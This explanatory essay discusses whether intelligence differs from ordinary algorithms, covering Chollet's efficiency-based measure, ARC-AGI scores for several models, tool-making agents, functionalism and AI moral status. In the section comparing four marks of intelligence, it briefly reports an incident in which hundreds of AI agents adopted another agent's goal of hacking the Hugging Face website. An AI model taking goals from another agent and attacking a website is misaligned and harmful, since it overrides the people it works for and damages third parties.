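Suppose three programs, A, B and C, play a game equally well, so their tournament results would not distinguish them. A and B learned to play, while C follows rules its programmer wrote. A is more intelligent than B because it reached the same skill with less experience. C has learned nothing, and the only intelligence involved was the programmer's.

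In the formal version, Chollet separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces. The system responds to a series of situations from a task, gets feedback on each response and updates itself. It then outputs a program for that task, and the evaluation tests the program on new situations without further help from the system. For example, a training algorithm for games is an intelligent system, and the network it produces for one game is a skill program. Chollet ranks the system above the program because the system could have produced a different program for a different task. He compares a finished program to the ink and paper of a written proof.

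Chollet's measure also applies to Block's machine, whose efficiency is practically zero because all 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries count as prior knowledge. The machine would seem to learn a card game that the judge explained to it, but only because the programmers would have included conversations in which it appears to learn.

It is less clear how the measure applies to a language model, because the model's weights normally stay fixed after training. On its own, the model looks like a finished skill program. But a model that writes down what it has discovered about a game, and reads its notes before the next move, gets better at the game, so the system is still learning if the notes count as part of it.

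*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. An old judge might pick up new skills slowly and still reason superbly about a difficult case. Chollet presents his definition as useful for research, not as the one true definition. He also rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all agents on one absolute scale, because even human intelligence is specialised. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb at finding the longest.

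### Scores on unfamiliar puzzles

Chollet designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to go with his definition. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge that people probably have from birth, about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

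The ARC Prize Foundation runs the current versions, called ARC-AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two members of the public. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and what counts as winning, and they score higher by using fewer actions.

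ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The last figure comes from a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. In the standard set-up the same model scored 70.3%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. Other models show a similar gap:

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
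| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard set-up, 81.2%. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of only 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes the standard set-up as intentionally generic, whereas commercial developers fit the surrounding software to each model. The standard set-up is better for comparing models, but the adapted one is closer to the conditions in which people took the test, because human players remember their earlier moves. The gap between the two scores also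 shows that the score depends on both the model and its software.

The efficiency results bear most directly on Chollet's definition. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public. On 96% of levels in the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it needed about half as many. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from AI.

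So the best models now learn these games with less practice than people typically need. It is harder to say whether they are more intelligent in Chollet's sense, because his measure also takes into account a learner's prior knowledge. In 2019 he wrote that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more prior knowledge than it assumes. Language models were trained on vast amounts of text and code, much of it about games. Broad training can't explain every result, since Faisal also reports that a tiny model trained from scratch got 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. But nobody has worked out how much of a large model's score comes from broad training.

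The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which real life often lacks, and ARC Prize doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims about AI, called the model impressive and said the key question was how robust its abilities are. A test on which models score 100% can't settle that question. ARC Prize plans a fourth version of the test for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

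### Comparing the four marks

The table applies the four candidate marks to three of the earlier test cases, to natural selection, and to a language-model agent.

| System | Range of goals | Learning new skills | Taking on new goals | Making new tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mergesort | Sorting | None | A different order | None |
| Thermostat | One temperature | None | A different temperature | None |
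| Natural selection | Very wide | Extremely slow | When breeders choose who reproduces | Eyes, wings, brains |
| Traditional chess program | Winning at chess | None | A different scoring rule | None |
| Language-model agent | Wide | Fast in unfamiliar games | Most goals that a user can describe | Programs for the task at hand |

Breadth, which the Legg–Hutter measure relies on, separates the agent from mergesort, the thermostat and the chess program, but not from natural selection or a version of Block's table that covered actions as well as words. Chollet notes that evolution, markets and companies all fit common definitions of intelligence, and thinks the only reason people don't call them intelligent is that they aren't human-like enough. Yudkowsky excludes evolution because it needs an absurd number of trials, which is a better reason because it doesn't depend on resemblance to people.

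The ability to take on new goals makes agents easy to direct, and therefore very useful. The goals don't have to come from people. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted a goal that another AI agent had given them, which was to hack the website Hugging Face. But this ability is a poor mark of intelligence. A crow is surely more intelligent than a spreadsheet's solver, but the solver will try to maximise any formula that someone types in, while the crow doesn't take on goals that others give it.

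Making tools looks more promising. Critics of the toolbox view complained that it couldn't explain where new tools come from, and we can now watch an agent make them. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run its own code, the model built a separate set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat rules and one for guards on patrol. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened. Its tools across the games included search algorithms, so the agent was writing optimisers and adding them to its toolbox.

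*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a smaller system that works in a similar way. It tests guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions, and saves the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and any reusable scripts in files. It scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any one component, which broadly fits the toolbox view.

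Yet tool-making can't be the whole answer either. Natural selection made the human brain, an extremely versatile tool, and compilers turn programmers' code into machine-readable programs. The agent's tools are more impressive than a compiler's because nobody specified them. They are more impressive than evolution's in efficiency, because they took only minutes and few trials to make.

Efficient learning is the best single mark of the four. It excludes mergesort, the thermostat, the chess program and Block's table, and it puts natural selection near the bottom. It must be combined with breadth, which Chollet includes as "scope of tasks", because a spam filter that could learn its user's idea of junk mail from ten messages would learn very efficiently but learn only one thing. A system that quickly learns many kinds of skills can usually also serve new goals and make new tools, so those two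 abilities are better treated as signs of intelligence than as part of what it is.

### Kind or degree?

The best reason to think that intelligence differs in kind from other algorithms is that it learns, while mergesort is the same program after sorting a million lists as it was before. Mergesort learns nothing, so the difference is not just in how fast they learn. An adding machine and a general-purpose computer differ in a similar way. The adding machine can't play chess however long it runs, but the computer can if it is given a different program. A system that can write and run its own programs seems to differ from a fixed algorithm in the same way. ARC Prize also observed a nearly all-or-nothing pattern in the strongest models, which generally play a game about as efficiently as people once they have grasped how it works.

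The argument that intelligence differs from other algorithms only in degree starts with the systems in between. A thermostat could record when the house is usually empty and adjust its schedule. A chess program could revise its scoring rule after each loss. Other programs learn any board game from its rules, and language-model agents learn games without being told the rules. It would be arbitrary to pick one step in this series as the point where intelligence begins. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* treats general intelligence as a scale, and Levine treats agency the same way.

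Chollet's comparison with physical fitness also supports this view. Fit people tend to do well at running, swimming and climbing, so fitness looks like one general ability, but no degree of fitness would let anyone live on Venus. Similarly, human intelligence is broader than a beaver's but still narrow relative to all possible problems.

In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on low reasoning effort, 38.6% on medium, 54.8% on high and 62.7% on the maximum, all with the same weights. (It scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, so the rise isn't perfectly smooth.) A gradual rise in the total would be expected if the difference were one of degree, but it could also come from a model that either understands a game or doesn't, and understands more of the games when it thinks for longer.

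The difference between systems that learn and systems that don't does seem to be one of kind. But even a spam filter can learn. When people contrast intelligence with ordinary software, they mostly have in mind how much a system can learn and how little help it needs, and those are matters of degree.

### From "only an algorithm" to "no mind"

The common argument that an AI has no mind because it is only an algorithm depends on the premise that no algorithm could have a mind. Without that premise, it is no better than arguing that a novel has no plot because it is only ink on paper.

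Functionalists reject that premise and hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. A turnstile, for example, is "locked" if pushing it does nothing and a coin makes it turn, whether it contains springs or electronics. On this view, pain is roughly the state that injury normally causes and that normally leads to distress and attempts to get away, whatever that state is made of. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, describes the simplest version, in which mental states are states of a Turing machine, an abstract computer. Having a mind would then mean running the right algorithm. Not every algorithm would have a mind, since nothing in mergesort plays the role of pain or belief.

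Functionalism also doesn't attribute a mind to the lookup table, which has no inner states that act on one another as beliefs and desires do. Block's more troubling example is a body that acts like a person but contains a crowd of tiny people who together reproduce the causal roles of a person's mental states. Functionalism implies that this body has a mind. Some functionalists accept this because they think no internal difference can matter if it never affects what the system would do. Block thinks the lookup table is a counterexample to that principle. A functionalist can still reply that the crowd, unlike the table, has the internal organisation a mind requires.

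Biological views support a version of the inference, but only for consciousness. On these views, consciousness depends on something that living things have, perhaps the chemistry of nerve cells or the work of keeping a body alive. A computer could then run the same algorithm as a brain and feel nothing, just as a computer simulating a rainstorm stays dry. It would lack consciousness because it lacks the biology, not because it runs an algorithm, since a living brain may run algorithms too. Someone who holds such a view can still agree that the computer is highly intelligent.

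Functionalists reply that a simulated calculation is a real calculation, even though simulated rain is not real rain. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like rain or calculation, and reading a system's code or testing it will not settle this.

### Consciousness and moral status

Whether a system is an optimiser doesn't settle whether it is conscious. A program that uses gradient descent to find the square root of two moves towards a target and recovers if someone overwrites its estimate, yet hardly anyone supposes that it minds the interference. A person lying in a dark room with a migraine may be pursuing no goal but is certainly conscious. Pain may have evolved because it helps animals avoid harm, which would connect consciousness with optimising in their case, but a thermostat's control of temperature gives no reason to think that it feels cold.

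Whether an AI is an optimiser may also matter to its moral status, which a being has if its interests count for their own sake. If only pleasure and suffering matter, an AI's moral status depends on whether it is conscious, not on whether it optimises. Some philosophers believe that frustrating a desire can harm someone who feels nothing. If so, optimising is more relevant. They would still have to say which optimisers have desires, since opening a window frustrates a thermostat in some sense but does not wrong it.

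A language-model agent is a harder case, because it can reason about its task at length and persist through obstacles for days. Yet it may pursue a user's goal and, a few hours later, an unrelated one. Even if it has desires while it works, interrupting it might not frustrate anything it would have gone on wanting.
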